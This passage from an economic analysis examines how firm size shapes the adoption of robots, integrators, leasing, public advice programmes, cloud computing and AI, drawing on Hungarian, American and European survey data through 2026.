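Managers who know little about robots can also be too optimistic. The Arizona company, for example, took almost seven years to find a good task for its robot. A survey of why firms don't automate will reveal only the pessimists' mistakes, because the optimists already own a robot.

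A manager can even be right not to investigate robots when one would be profitable. Suppose a proper assessment costs €10,000 in consultants' fees and the owner's time, and has a one-in-five chance of finding a profitable use. If a small firm would then gain €30,000, the assessment is worth €6,000 on average, less than it costs. For a company with ten times the output and potential gain, it is worth €60,000. All the small firms would sensibly skip the assessment, although a fifth of them would have profited from a robot. Their managers might tell an interviewer that robots can't be used in their business, even though they have never checked.

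On this reading, the Danish answers probably reflect both sound judgement about volume and untested beliefs about technology. Better information would change some decisions, but only if it took the manager very little time.

Teknologisk Institut's *Cobots i dansk produktion* (2020) found that companies hoping to start using collaborative robots (cobots) concentrated on financial gains, while those that already had them put more weight on keeping up with technology, developing employees and being an attractive place to work. One production manager at a mid-sized manufacturer said that what mattered was the learning, not the payback. Some users may say this because the financial return disappointed them, but learning is valuable to a company that expects to install more robots, since each installation makes the next one easier. A small firm with only one suitable job for a robot would have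 much less use for what it learned.

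## Integrators, leasing and public advice

An integrator installs robots for many customers, so it can use what it learns on one job in the next. It can also employ a robot programmer full time by dividing the programmer's time among several firms, none of which could justify the salary alone. A firm short of capital may be able to rent a robot, and some governments help pay for advice or equipment.

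### What an integrator does

Projects vary, but an integrator usually works through these steps:

1. An engineer visits the factory, watches people do the job, and collects sample parts and figures on output and batch sizes.
2. The integrator tries the job on the samples and quotes a price and a cycle time, which is how long the robot will need per part.
3. If the customer orders the cell, engineers design it, buy the arm and other equipment, then build and program the cell in their own workshop.
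4. The customer comes to see the cell make real parts, while faults are still fairly cheap to correct.
5. The integrator installs the cell at the customer's factory, completes the risk assessment and repeats the test.
6. The customer's staff learn to start the cell, clear jams and switch between programs, and the customer formally accepts it.

In the EU, the company that assembles a robot cell normally counts as the manufacturer of a new machine and has to declare it safe. A firm that builds its own cell takes on that duty.

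After the handover, an employee usually deals with jams and other small faults. The integrator corrects defects under warranty, then works under a service contract or charges per visit. The robot's manufacturer can repair the arm but probably doesn't know the gripper, the fixtures or the program, so the customer has to go back to the integrator when these fail to work together.

In *Report finds that while 500k+ robots were installed last year, partner layer*, Stieler (2026) calls it a myth that cobots make integrators unnecessary. Stieler argues that even simple robots need other equipment, a risk assessment and someone who knows the production process. Stieler's consultancy compiles market data on integrators and so has an interest in presenting them as important, but a manager at FANUC, which sells cobots, has made much the same point.

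### How Hungarian firms buy robots

Hungarian tax records of sales between firms are the best evidence of how much adopters rely on integrators. Between 2015 and 2021, the 352 integrators that Békés and colleagues identified sold to 6,809 firms. The number of buyers per year rose from 1,766 to 3,216. Manufacturers made 53% of the purchases, and wholesalers and retailers made 19%.

To compare ways of buying robots, the researchers looked only at firms that were active in all seven years, and left out the very smallest. Of the 3,762 adopters among these firms, only 177 had imported robots themselves. The other 3,585, or 95%, had bought from integrators. Some of the importers also used integrators, so fewer than 177 firms adopted robots without one.

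The study explains the choice with a model. Buying directly has a high fixed cost, since the firm needs its own specialists to install and maintain the robots. An integrator lowers this fixed cost but adds a mark-up to the price of capital, so the firm saves less on each unit it produces. If R is the firm's revenue before automating and σ measures how strongly customers respond to price, its yearly profit is

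- without robots: R/σ
- through an integrator: G₁R/σ − f₁
- buying directly: G₂R/σ − f₂

where f₁ is smaller than f₂, and G₁ and G₂ are the factors by which robots raise profit before fixed costs. With wages set to 1 and the cost of capital at r, which is less than 1, these factors are

G₂ = r^(−κ(σ−1))

G₁ = G₂ × λ^(−(α+κ)(σ−1))

Here α is the share of tasks that machines already do, κ is the extra share that robots take over, and λ, which is greater than 1, is the integrator's mark-up. The mark-up applies to all the firm's capital because, in the model, new robots have to be integrated with the existing machines. λ is small enough that G₁ stays above 1.

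Using an integrator beats not automating if R/σ is greater than f₁/(G₁ − 1). Buying directly beats using an integrator if R/σ is greater than (f₂ − f₁)/(G₂ − G₁).

Suppose an integrator's robots raise profit by 20% at a fixed cost of €30,000 a year, while robots bought directly raise it by 30% at a fixed cost of €100,000.

| Yearly profit before automating | Gain through an integrator | Gain from buying directly | Best choice |
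|---|---|---|---|
| €100,000 | −€10,000 | −€70,000 | No robots |
| €200,000 | €10,000 | −€40,000 | Integrator |
| €500,000 | €70,000 | €50,000 | Integrator |
| €1,000,000 | €170,000 | €200,000 | Direct purchase |

Firms should use an integrator if their profit is between €150,000 and €700,000. Without integrators, a firm would need a profit of about €333,000 to automate, so integrators allow firms with profits between €150,000 and €333,000 to automate too. Firms would use integrators only if doing so saved them enough compared with buying directly. If the fixed cost of using one were €70,000, every firm large enough to automate would do better to buy directly.

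The Hungarian firms differ in size as the model predicts. Compared with non-adopters in the same industry, firms that bought from integrators had about three times as many employees, and direct importers had six to seven times as many. Both groups also produced more per worker, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for initial sales, foreign trade and foreign ownership.

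These comparisons don't show how many firms adopted robots only because integrators existed, since some would otherwise have imported their own. Békés and colleagues come closer to cause and effect by looking at the integrators' foreign suppliers. When those suppliers' countries exported more to economies similar to Hungary, the integrators' sales grew, which the researchers take as a sign that better foreign technology encourages robot adoption. But the estimates are significant only at the 10% level, and an integrator's sales can also grow because existing customers buy more.

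### Whether every purchase was a robot

The tax records don't show what each firm bought, so some of the purchases from integrators may not have been robots. According to industry figures cited in the study, Hungary had 18 robots per 10,000 employees in 2010 and 84 in 2018. Hungarian manufacturing employs about a million people, so the number of robots rose by about 6,600, or roughly 800 a year. Yet in 2018 alone, 2,470 firms each spent at least €15,000 with an integrator, and the country's car plants must have taken many of the new robots. Robot sales were probably above that average by 2018, but it still seems likely that many of these firms bought something else.

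The study therefore probably overstates the number of adopters, but its main finding doesn't depend on every purchase being a robot. Integrators would still have supplied 91% of adopters if only half of the 3,585 firms had bought a robot, and 80% if only a fifth had.

### Knowledge held outside the firm

More than a third of the Hungarian adopters, 1,355 firms, bought only once in seven years. Direct importers tended to buy more regularly. A firm that buys once has little chance to learn how to design or change a cell. The integrator employs the people who know how, and may also hold the drawings, the original program and the passwords.

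This dependence can get expensive if the product changes often. A workshop that introduces 20 new parts a year and needs a €1,500 visit from the integrator for each would pay €30,000 a year. In the earlier break-even example, that would raise the minimum output from 50,000 parts to 80,000. Another integrator might charge less per visit but would first have to work out what its predecessor had done, so the original integrator can charge more for service than it could have before the sale.

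Integrators are often small firms too. Stieler has staff figures for roughly 3,400 robot suppliers and integrators worldwide, and 54% of them employ fewer than 50 people. A customer may depend on a single engineer there, who could leave or retire just as the customer's own programmer could. In Hungary, integrators are more concentrated in a few regions than manufacturers are, so a factory elsewhere may wait longer for a visit.

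A customer can reduce the risk by insisting on a copy of the program, full documentation and a guaranteed response time, and by having an employee work alongside the integrator. Doing everything in-house is also risky. *Made Smarter Adoption Programme Final Impact Evaluation* (Barrett, 2025) describes a British plastics manufacturer that had to cut back its digital plans considerably when a key employee left. Another firm in the evaluation outsourced custom coding to a provider in India and had long delays. Firms face a similar choice between outsiders and their own staff when they set up or monitor AI agents.

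### Robots by the hour or month

Under "robotics as a service", a provider owns the robot and charges the firm by the month or hour. *Scaling Robotics for Small-to-Mid-Sized Manufacturers* (Association for Advancing Automation, 2025) explains that the fee spreads the cost of equipment, installation and training over time. Many providers include maintenance and software updates, so the firm does not have to find a technician.

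In principle, an hourly fee removes the break-even output altogether. Renting is worthwhile if

sq > p

where s is the saving per part, q is the number of parts the robot makes in an hour, and p is the hourly fee. If a robot makes 30 parts an hour, saves €1 on each and costs €20 an hour, the firm gains €10 an hour whether it makes 5,000 parts a year or 500,000. But if the provider insists on payment for at least 2,000 hours a year, the firm owes €40,000 regardless and needs to make 40,000 parts to cover it. The minimum charge has turned the fee back into a fixed cost.

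Renting also transfers risk to the provider. In the earlier example, a firm bought a €200,000 installation, lost its customer after two years and ended up €55,000 short. If it had rented the installation for €55,000 a year with the right to cancel, it would have been €10,000 ahead. The provider would have collected €110,000 in fees and €25,000 from selling the robot, leaving it €65,000 short before interest. To break even on a two-year contract, the provider would have to charge €87,500 a year, well above the €60,000 a year that the robot saves.

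Providers therefore have good reason to ask for long contracts or to prefer standard jobs, such as stacking boxes on pallets, because they can move most of the equipment to another customer. A workshop that needs special fixtures for every part is a less attractive customer. Renting also doesn't remove the work of preparing for each new product, and under an hourly contract the firm may have to pay while the robot stands idle.

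A3, which represents companies that sell and rent robots, says that renting was key for AA Precision Tooling, a manufacturer that had hesitated over the cost of a robotic machining cell. The manufacturer's output rose by 60% after the installation, and it produced less scrap. The example shows that renting can work for a small manufacturer, but not how often it does, and A3 doesn't give the rental fee.

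### The US Manufacturing Extension Partnership

The United States, Britain and South Korea are among the countries that subsidise advice or equipment for smaller manufacturers. Public advice makes economic sense if an adviser who has seen fifty similar workshops can do an assessment for less than the owner's average gain, or if other firms learn from the result. One argument for making advice free is that an owner may sensibly skip an assessment. In the earlier example, it cost €10,000 for an average gain of €6,000. If the government paid, the owner would accept, but the country would still be €4,000 worse off.

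Congress created the Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP) in 1988. Its centers, in every state and Puerto Rico, give small and mid-sized manufacturers technical help, training and business advice, only some of it about automation. In *Evaluating the Impact of Manufacturing Extension Services on Establishment Performance* (2017), Lipscomb, Youtie and colleagues matched about 7,500 client plants to census records from 1997, 2002 and 2007 and compared these plants with others.

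From 2002 to 2007, sales per production worker grew by 2.6% more at client plants than at the others. Value added per worker, a better measure of productivity, grew by 1% more, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Value added per worker grew by 3% more at clients with fewer than 20 employees and by 6.3% less at those with 100 to 249.

The published estimates are weaker than Lipscomb and colleagues' conclusion that the smallest clients gained significantly whichever method was used. The 3% gain is not statistically significant. A second method, which compares plants with the same starting productivity, shows a borderline significant gain of 3.4% for 2002–2007 and a clearly significant gain of 5.3% for 1997–2002. For clients of all sizes in 1997–2002, one method shows lower productivity growth than at other plants, and the other shows a gain of 1.9%.

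Clients were also 18% less likely to close. But a plant that closed in 1998 had little time to become a client, so clients would appear to survive longer even if the advice did nothing. The researchers also couldn't fully correct for plants choosing to seek help. However, they couldn't match roughly 80% of clients to census records, and many of these probably ended up in the comparison group, which made the programme look less effective. The evidence suggests a modest benefit for very small plants and little or none for larger ones.

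*President's 2027 Budget to Kill Manufacturing Extension Partnership* credits the partnership with $15 billion in new and retained sales and over 108,000 jobs in fiscal year 2024. Some clients would have made the sales anyway, so comparing clients with other plants is much more informative than a total like this.

The programme's future is uncertain. IndustryWeek's *Trump Administration Plans to Defund MEPs Next Year, Ignoring Congress’ Allocation* reports that in October 2025 the acting head of NIST, which runs the programme, wrote that the agency would end it because it was inconsistent with the commerce secretary's priorities. Congress still provided $175 million and barred the agency from cutting the number of centers. *Defend American Manufacturing Act* (2026), a document from Senator Schiff's office promoting a bill to protect the programme, says the Commerce Department withheld money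 and nearly 90% of centers froze hiring or laid off staff.

The president's 2027 budget proposal would eliminate funding for the MEP, which it calls "underperforming and unnecessary", according to Manufacturing Dive. Yet in 2026 NIST invited bids to run 14 centers, which Graham and Hujber see as a sign that many of the troubles may be over. The awards are meant to last five years, but NIST promises money only for the first, which makes it hard for a center to hire an experienced engineer.

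### Made Smarter in Britain

Britain's Made Smarter Adoption programme offers manufacturers an adviser, a "digital roadmap" of technologies to consider, management training, and grants of up to £20,000 that the firm must match. It began as a pilot in north-west England in 2018 and later spread to four more regions. Barrett reports that the programme cost £19.8 million between 2022 and the end of 2024. In that time 1,472 firms worked on roadmaps, 60% more than planned, and 527 received grants. The programme spent about £9,000 per roadmap, excluding grants.

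More than 80% of participants surveyed felt better able to choose a technology supplier, which matters to owners who would otherwise rely on the supplier's own advice. CIIP, a policy research group at the University of Cambridge, found in an earlier study that 97% of firms that adopted digital technologies reported benefits.

Measured effects on business results depend heavily on the comparison group. Ipsos' *MSA programme Evaluation* compared firms that had at least started a roadmap with three different groups, using government business records up to 2023.

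| Compared with | Effect on turnover | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|
| Similar manufacturers outside the programme | +16%* | +12%* |
| Firms that enquired but went no further | +1% | 0% |
| Firms that joined the programme later | −3% | −1% |

*\* Statistically significant at the 1% level.*

The large gains in the top row are probably not due to the programme. Supported firms were already growing faster than the similar manufacturers before they joined, presumably because ambitious owners are more likely to ask for help. Firms that enquired or joined later are a fairer comparison because they had shown the same interest. Compared with them, the effect is close to zero, although the margins of error allow for turnover gains of up to about 7% over firms that only enquired and up to about 3% over later joiners. Some benefits may take longer to appear, or show up as lower costs rather than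 higher sales.

Of the firms surveyed, 78% adopted some new digital technology after taking part in the programme. The participants' average score on a nine-level scale of digital readiness rose from 3.5 to 4.1, which Barrett considers evidence of an important effect. But the average for firms that enquired and went no further also rose, from 3.3 to 3.7, so the programme may have added only about 0.2 of a level. Half of the participants said they would have carried out their projects anyway, but more slowly.

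The grant is too small to help much with robots. In the earlier break-even example, a €20,000 grant towards a €200,000 installation would lower the minimum output only from 50,000 parts to 45,000. A textile manufacturer told the evaluators that £20,000 was "totally inadequate" for developing a custom robotic process. The grants made more difference to small, well-defined projects. A drinks manufacturer that was losing 4–5% of its barrels each year bought a radio-tag tracking system, and the grant shortened the payback period from 2–3 years to 1–1.5 years.

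According to the consultancy LeanIQ's *Made Smarter UK wide digital transformation support guide*, the government has committed £99 million from 2026 to extend Made Smarter across England and reach 5,500 more manufacturers. That averages £18,000 per firm for advice, training and grants combined, so most of the firms that want a robot will still have to pay for nearly all of it themselves.

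## How use of the internet, cloud computing and AI varies with firm size

Few small firms needed an integrator or a grant to start using email. They paid an internet provider a monthly fee, and employees learned the basics in an afternoon. In this respect the internet and cloud computing are more like AI than robots are, and economists have had longer to study their spread than AI's. Figures on AI use by firm size are now available for the United States and much of Europe, although surveys of the same country can give very different estimates of how many firms use it.

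### Basic and advanced use of the internet

*Digital Dispersion* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2002) divided business use of the internet into "participation", which meant basics such as email and browsing, and "enhancement", which meant using internet technology to change how the business worked, for example by selling online. The data came from surveys of firms' computer equipment by the marketing company Harte Hanks and covered 86,879 American business establishments at the end of 2000.

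About 89% of the establishments used the internet for basic purposes such as email, and in most industries nearly all did. Only about 13% used it for advanced purposes such as taking orders online, and most of these were in industries that already relied heavily on computers. An email account was cheap and worked the same way in every firm. To take orders online, a firm had to connect a website to its stock records and accounts and change people's jobs to match, and much of that cost was as high for a small firm as for a large one.

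The economic benefits may have been just as concentrated. In *The Internet and Local Wages* (2012), the same economists found that advanced internet use was associated with substantial wage growth in only 6% of American counties, which were already rich, populous and well educated. Neither study is very informative about small firms, though, because the Harte Hanks data left out establishments with fewer than 100 employees.

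Latvian figures fill some of that gap. Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026), a release from the national statistics office, gives the share of firms using each of several technologies in 2026. In these figures, small firms have 10 to 49 employees and large firms have at least 250.

| Technology | Small | Medium-sized | Large | Large ÷ small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
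| Fixed internet connection | 80.5% | 93.3% | 99.1% | 1.2 |
| Website | 65.9% | 91.6% | 97.8% | 1.5 |
| Social media | 57.1% | 76.2% | 96.1% | 1.7 |
| Paid cloud services | 46.0% | 66.6% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| Business management software (ERP) | 33.0% | 63.9% | 96.1% | 2.9 |
| Customer management software (CRM) | 15.8% | 36.0% | 61.6% | 3.9 |
| AI | 15.3% | 28.8% | 62.9% | 4.1 |
| Data analysis software (BI) | 10.6% | 33.4% | 78.2% | 7.4 |

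Large Latvian firms are equally likely to use social media and ERP software, which links a firm's orders, stock and accounts. Small firms are far more likely to use social media than ERP. ERP is harder to adopt because someone has to fit the software to the business, whereas anyone can open a social media account. A small firm may also need ERP less, since an owner with 12 employees can often check the stock by walking into the storeroom.

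AI use varies with firm size in almost the same way as the use of CRM software, which keeps track of customers and sales. This is a little surprising, because a firm can start using a chatbot as easily as it can open a social media account. But AI is much newer than social media, and the gap between small and large firms could still narrow.

### Renting computing power

A firm that uses cloud computing rents processing power, storage or software over the internet instead of buying its own servers. Suppose a server costs €12,000 a year, including the technician who looks after it, while a cloud provider charges €20 per employee per month. A 10-person firm would pay €2,400 a year for the cloud. Owning the server would be cheaper only for firms with more than 50 employees.

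Renting computing from a cloud provider is like renting a robot, but it suits small customers better. When a customer cancels, the provider can give the same computer to someone else within minutes, so it has less reason to insist on a long contract.

Firms that expect to grow have more reason to sign up for the cloud, so simply comparing cloud users with other firms can't show whether renting helped young firms. In *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth*, DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis (2020) instead used differences in when fast fibre broadband reached parts of the United Kingdom. Fibre made the cloud more practical, and a firm had little control over when it arrived. They found that the cloud helped young firms grow but did little for their productivity. Older firms mainly changed where their employees worked. Jin and McElheran, in *Economies before Scale*, likewise found that young American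 manufacturing plants benefited from buying IT as a service.

The British result depends on fibre helping firms mainly through the cloud. If fibre also brought them more online customers, some of the growth came from those customers. Small firms are also not always young. A 40-year-old family workshop with 15 employees may have an old server, old software and settled habits.

Renting computing through the cloud has not removed the gap in use between small and large firms. In Latvia, the share of small firms paying for cloud services rose by 5.8 percentage points in the past year and the share of large firms by 3.9, so the gap shrank only from about 43 points to 41.

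AI built into a shared platform may help small firms more. In *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese e-commerce platform that in 2024 added generative AI to the software its sellers use to run their shops. The platform developed the models, supplied the data and gave every seller ready-made applications, for example to write product descriptions. The researchers matched sellers that used the AI with similar ones that didn't and compared how their sales changed, among firms with annual sales below 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000).

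Adopters' monthly sales rose by 51.6%, mostly because they received 47.0% more orders. The smallest firms had the largest proportional gains. Adopters also spent less staff time on each order. Barwick and colleagues conclude that AI expanded the market and didn't merely shift sales from other sellers to adopters.

The gains are very large, and matching can't fully account for sellers who started using the AI just as they decided to put more effort into their shops, though a second method meant to address this problem gave similar results. Online shops are also an unusually easy case because most of a seller's work already happens inside the platform's software. Most of a builder's work happens elsewhere, and no single platform holds all the data a builder would want an AI system to use.

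### AI use in American firms

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks American employers every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Its sample of about 1.2 million businesses is split into six groups that take turns, so each business answers once every 12 weeks. Around the turn of 2026, 18% of firms used AI, and those firms employed 32% of the workers.

Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to 4 October 2026 for each size class:

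| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, AI use hardly varies with size, though the smallest firms use it slightly more than those with 5 to 19 employees. One reason may be that a firm with three employees has nobody to do its marketing or bookkeeping. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024) points out that AI can do work that a small firm would otherwise have to hire someone for or outsource. Many of the smallest firms are also new, and new firms tend to use more AI. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) analysed a 2018 survey of 850,000 firms, conducted before chatbots were common. The 2024 version, *A.I. Adoption in America*, reports that younger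 firms were more likely to use AI than older firms of the same size and industry.

The share of all firms using AI reached 25.0% in the survey covering the two weeks to 1 November 2026, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a compilation of Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied. Most of the new users must have been small firms, because firms with 50 or more employees make up only 5% of the total. Even a rise of 20 percentage points in their rate would have added only one point to the national figure.

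AI use started to grow later in the year at small firms than at larger ones. The U.S. Census Bureau reported in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) that between December 2025 and early May 2026 AI use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly in smaller ones. The national rate then rose by about five points between May and October, which couldn't have happened without growth among the smallest firms.

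A firm's industry affects its use of AI at least as much as its size does. In May, about 40% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 14% of retailers. So a small software company is probably more likely to use AI than a much larger retail chain.

### Changes to the American question

These figures cannot be compared with those from before November 2025, when the Census Bureau widened its question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function. A machine shop that used a chatbot only to write quotes and job adverts should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. An accountant who used AI to prepare clients' tax returns should have answered yes to both.

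The change therefore affected industries very differently. Allen calculates that the measured rate of AI use rose by 159% in manufacturing, from about 5% of firms to 12%, but by 47% in professional services, from about 23% to 33%. Many manufacturers had apparently been using AI in the office.

The new question also changed the pattern by firm size. Under the old question, firms with 1–49, 50–99 and 100–249 employees had similar rates of AI use, and only the largest group stood out. Under the new one, the rate rises steadily from 50 employees upwards. This may be because larger firms have more departments, such as personnel and legal, where someone might use AI without changing what the firm produces.

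A government shutdown made it harder to compare AI use before and after the survey question was reworded. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* reports that the survey collected no data from 1 October to 13 November 2025, just before the new wording was introduced. If the two series are joined, AI use by large firms rises from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026, but most of that increase is probably due to the change in wording.

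The question changed again on 19 October 2026, after a presidential order required federal agencies to rename AI. The survey began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The new term seems to have had little effect on the answers, although owners who use AI for routine tasks such as writing invoices might reasonably say they don't use superintelligence. In Kent Applied's table, the national rate was 24.6% in the last survey with the old term, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two with the new one.

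### How deeply firms use AI

From November 2025 to February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms additional questions about what they did with AI, and about 117,000 businesses answered. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the answers to separate three things that a yes-or-no question combines: whether a firm uses AI at all, which parts of the business use it, and what employees do with it.

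Most firms that use AI use it in only a few parts of the business. Of the 15 business functions the survey listed, such as finance and customer service, 57% of AI-using firms applied it in three or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common (52%), followed by strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production, distribution and purchasing were among the least common, although robots and other factory automation serve these functions.

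Employees' use is just as narrow. Among firms whose employees used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. About two-thirds of these firms limited it to three or fewer tasks. Two-thirds of users said AI helped employees with their tasks without taking any over, and 2% of firms had reduced employment because of it.

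Bonney and colleagues found that employees used AI at work in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms said the business itself used it. In at least 5% of firms, therefore, employees used AI although the firm had not adopted it. The true share must be higher, because some firms had adopted AI for a business function, perhaps customer chat on their website, without their employees using it in their own tasks.

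Firms that use AI in more functions tend to do better commercially. Deep use may improve their results, or successful firms may have the money and time to experiment. The number of functions is also an imperfect measure of depth in a small firm. A six-person company may have no research department or separate strategy, so using AI in three functions could affect half of what it does, while a multinational could count the same three functions after a few trials at headquarters.

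Firms in other countries report similarly light use. In a European Commission survey, 42% of small, medium-sized and slightly larger firms used AI or "algorithmic management", software that helps managers schedule and assess staff. Most users described their use as limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). In Germany, Engels and Scheufen (2026), in *KI in Unternehmen*, found that six in ten firms in industry and related services use AI, though often only free tools.

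### Why the others don't use it

When the Census Bureau first asked firms that didn't use AI for their reasons, in early 2024, the most common answer was that AI didn't apply to their business. Firms without robots had said much the same about robots. A three-person roofing company may well be right that it has no use for robots, but the answer is less convincing for AI, because the roofers also write quotes, chase late payments and answer emails.

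In a survey of small business owners by the American non-profit ICIC, almost three-quarters of those whose businesses didn't use AI said they didn't know enough about new digital tools. Others believed that AI wouldn't be useful to them. This is compatible with the Census result, since owners who don't know what the tools can do will often conclude that they don't apply. But the two surveys covered different groups and offered different choices, so we can't tell how many owners answered "not applicable" because they didn't know enough about AI.

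A lack of knowledge can disappear quickly when a technology is free to try and the owner's accountant or teenage children already use it. By contrast, an owner who wanted to learn about robots had to visit a trade fair or invite an integrator.

### AI use in European firms

The European Union's annual survey asks firms with at least 10 employees about a list of AI technologies. The share using at least one rose from 7.7% in 2021 (data.europa.eu) to 20% in 2025 (Eurostat, *Digitalisation in Europe*, 2026). Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, found that small and medium-sized firms lagged behind large ones in every country she examined.

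How far small firms lag varies a good deal. The EU figures below are Eurostat's, as reported by TechRound for 2023 and by Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026) for 2024. The Irish figures come from Ireland's statistics office, the CSO. The German figures come from the official survey, as reported in Retail-News' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen in Deutschland nutzt inzwischen KI* (2026).

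| Place and year | Small (10–49) | Large (250+) | Gap in points | Large ÷ small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2023 | 6.4% | 30.4% | 24 | 4.8 |
| EU, 2024 | 11% | 41% | 30 | 3.7 |
| Ireland, 2025 | 17.2% | 57.7% | 41 | 3.4 |
| Latvia, 2026 | 15.3% | 62.9% | 48 | 4.1 |
| Germany, 2026 | 33% | 73% | 40 | 2.2 |
| United States, October 2026 | 22–24% | 40.7% | 17–19 | 1.7–1.8 |

Differences in survey questions probably explain much of why large German firms appear to use AI far more than large American ones. The American survey asks about AI use in the past two weeks and gives a few examples of AI. The European survey names eight technologies, and a respondent who would have said no to "AI" may recognise one of them. Large firms are more likely than small ones to use at least one of the eight, so the European method may also widen the measured gap between large and small firms.

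Estimates of AI use differ even within Germany. *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), from the federal statistics office Destatis, puts it at 37% of firms with at least 10 employees, up from 26% in 2025. *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), from the digital industry's trade association Bitkom, puts it at 57% in September. Engels and Scheufen's 60% covers only industry and related services. All three show use growing fast, and nine in ten firms in the Bitkom survey see themselves as only beginning with AI.

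### Why executives report so much more AI

The estimates of AI use that differ most come from the Census Bureau and a survey of senior executives. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) worked with central banks to survey nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI, while the Census Bureau found 18% in the same months.

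The American answers came from the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which firms with 250 or more employees supply 27% of the responses but make up under 1% of American firms. The survey uses this mix because it is designed to describe where people work, and its estimate is that 78% of the American labour force works at firms that use AI. Allen thinks such differences in sampling and weighting are the biggest reason the surveys' results conflict.

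Weighting by employment raises the Census Bureau's figure from 18% to 32%, which would explain only 14 points of the 60-point gap between 18% and 78%. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as what counts as use, who answers for the firm, or which firms reply.

When asked about specific uses, the executives most often reported generating text with a language model, creating images and processing data. More than two-thirds of them used AI themselves in a typical week, for an average of 1.5 hours. An executive who asks a chatbot to improve a speech may count the firm as a user, while a manager filling in the Census form might consider that too trivial to mention, especially since the form's questions had covered only AI in production for two years.

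The Census respondents also seem to be unaware of some of their colleagues' AI use. In a household survey that Allen cites, 35% of American workers said in November 2025 that they had used generative AI for work in the previous week. According to the Census survey, 41% of workers were at firms where at least one employee used AI for work. Both figures can be right only if about 86% of the people at those firms, including cleaners and drivers, were using it. The household survey covers some people whom the Census survey leaves out, such as the self-employed, but they are too few to explain the discrepancy. More likely, many managers who answered no didn't know that their employees were using AI.

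Executives may instead overstate their firms' use of AI. Allen notes that firms' representatives, especially senior leaders, may face pressure to report AI use as an efficiency measure. Firms interested in AI may also be more willing to answer questions about it. This could affect the Census survey too, since only about one in ten businesses replied.

Payment records don't depend on what managers know about their firm's AI use, but they have other problems. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The data appear to come from Ramp, a provider of company payment cards whose customers are probably keener on new software than the average firm. Payment data leave out free tools, so they should give a lower figure than a survey of the same firms. The figure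 is instead twice the Census rate, which shows how much the result depends on which firms are counted.

The executives' answers and the Census results both show that AI had changed little by early 2026. About nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also conclude, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. The 69% is best read as the share of firms where at least one person uses AI, in a sample that overrepresents large firms. The Census figure is closer to the share of all firms whose managers consider AI part of the business. It is the better guide to small firms because nine in ten of its responses come from firms with fewer than 50 employees.

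### Is the gap closing?

AI has reached small firms much faster than robots did. Nearly a quarter of small American firms use AI four years after ChatGPT appeared, while only 2% of American firms used robots in 2018, decades after they became available. The relative gap between large and small firms in the United States is also narrower for AI. The largest firms are 1.7 to 1.8 times as likely as small ones to use it, whereas the largest firms in an industry were three times as likely as mid-ranked ones to use robots. The AI ratio is about the same as the ratio between the largest and mid-ranked firms for specialised software. But in Ireland, Latvia and the EU as a whole, the ratio for AI is above 3, which is no lower than the ratio for robots among Spanish manufacturers in 2002.

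Whether the gap is closing depends on how one measures it. In the EU, the ratio of large to small fell from 4.8 to 3.7 between 2023 and 2024, while the gap in percentage points grew from 24 to 30. Both happen when small firms follow large ones at a constant distance. Suppose adoption in both groups follows the S-curve with b = 0.3 and every firm eventually adopts, but small firms are always five years behind:

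| Small firms | Large firms | Gap in points | Large ÷ small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 23 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 82% | 32 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 98% | 8 | 1.1 |

The ratio of large-firm to small-firm adoption falls throughout, and the gap in percentage points grows and then shrinks, even though small firms' delay in adopting never shortens. A falling ratio therefore doesn't prove that small firms are catching up, nor does a growing gap prove that they are falling behind.

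The same curve gives a fairer test. If small and large firms in the EU had stayed the same distance apart on it, large firms would have risen from 30.4% to about 44% as small firms rose from 6.4% to 11%. Large firms reached only 41%, so small firms may have gained on them slightly. In the United States, large firms pulled further ahead in 2026. The average for all firms, nearly all of them small, rose from about 18% at the start of the year to 23% in early October. At the same distance apart, large firms would have risen from about 30% to 37%, but they reached almost 41%. Retail-News reports that AI also spread faster in large German firms than in small ones over the past year.

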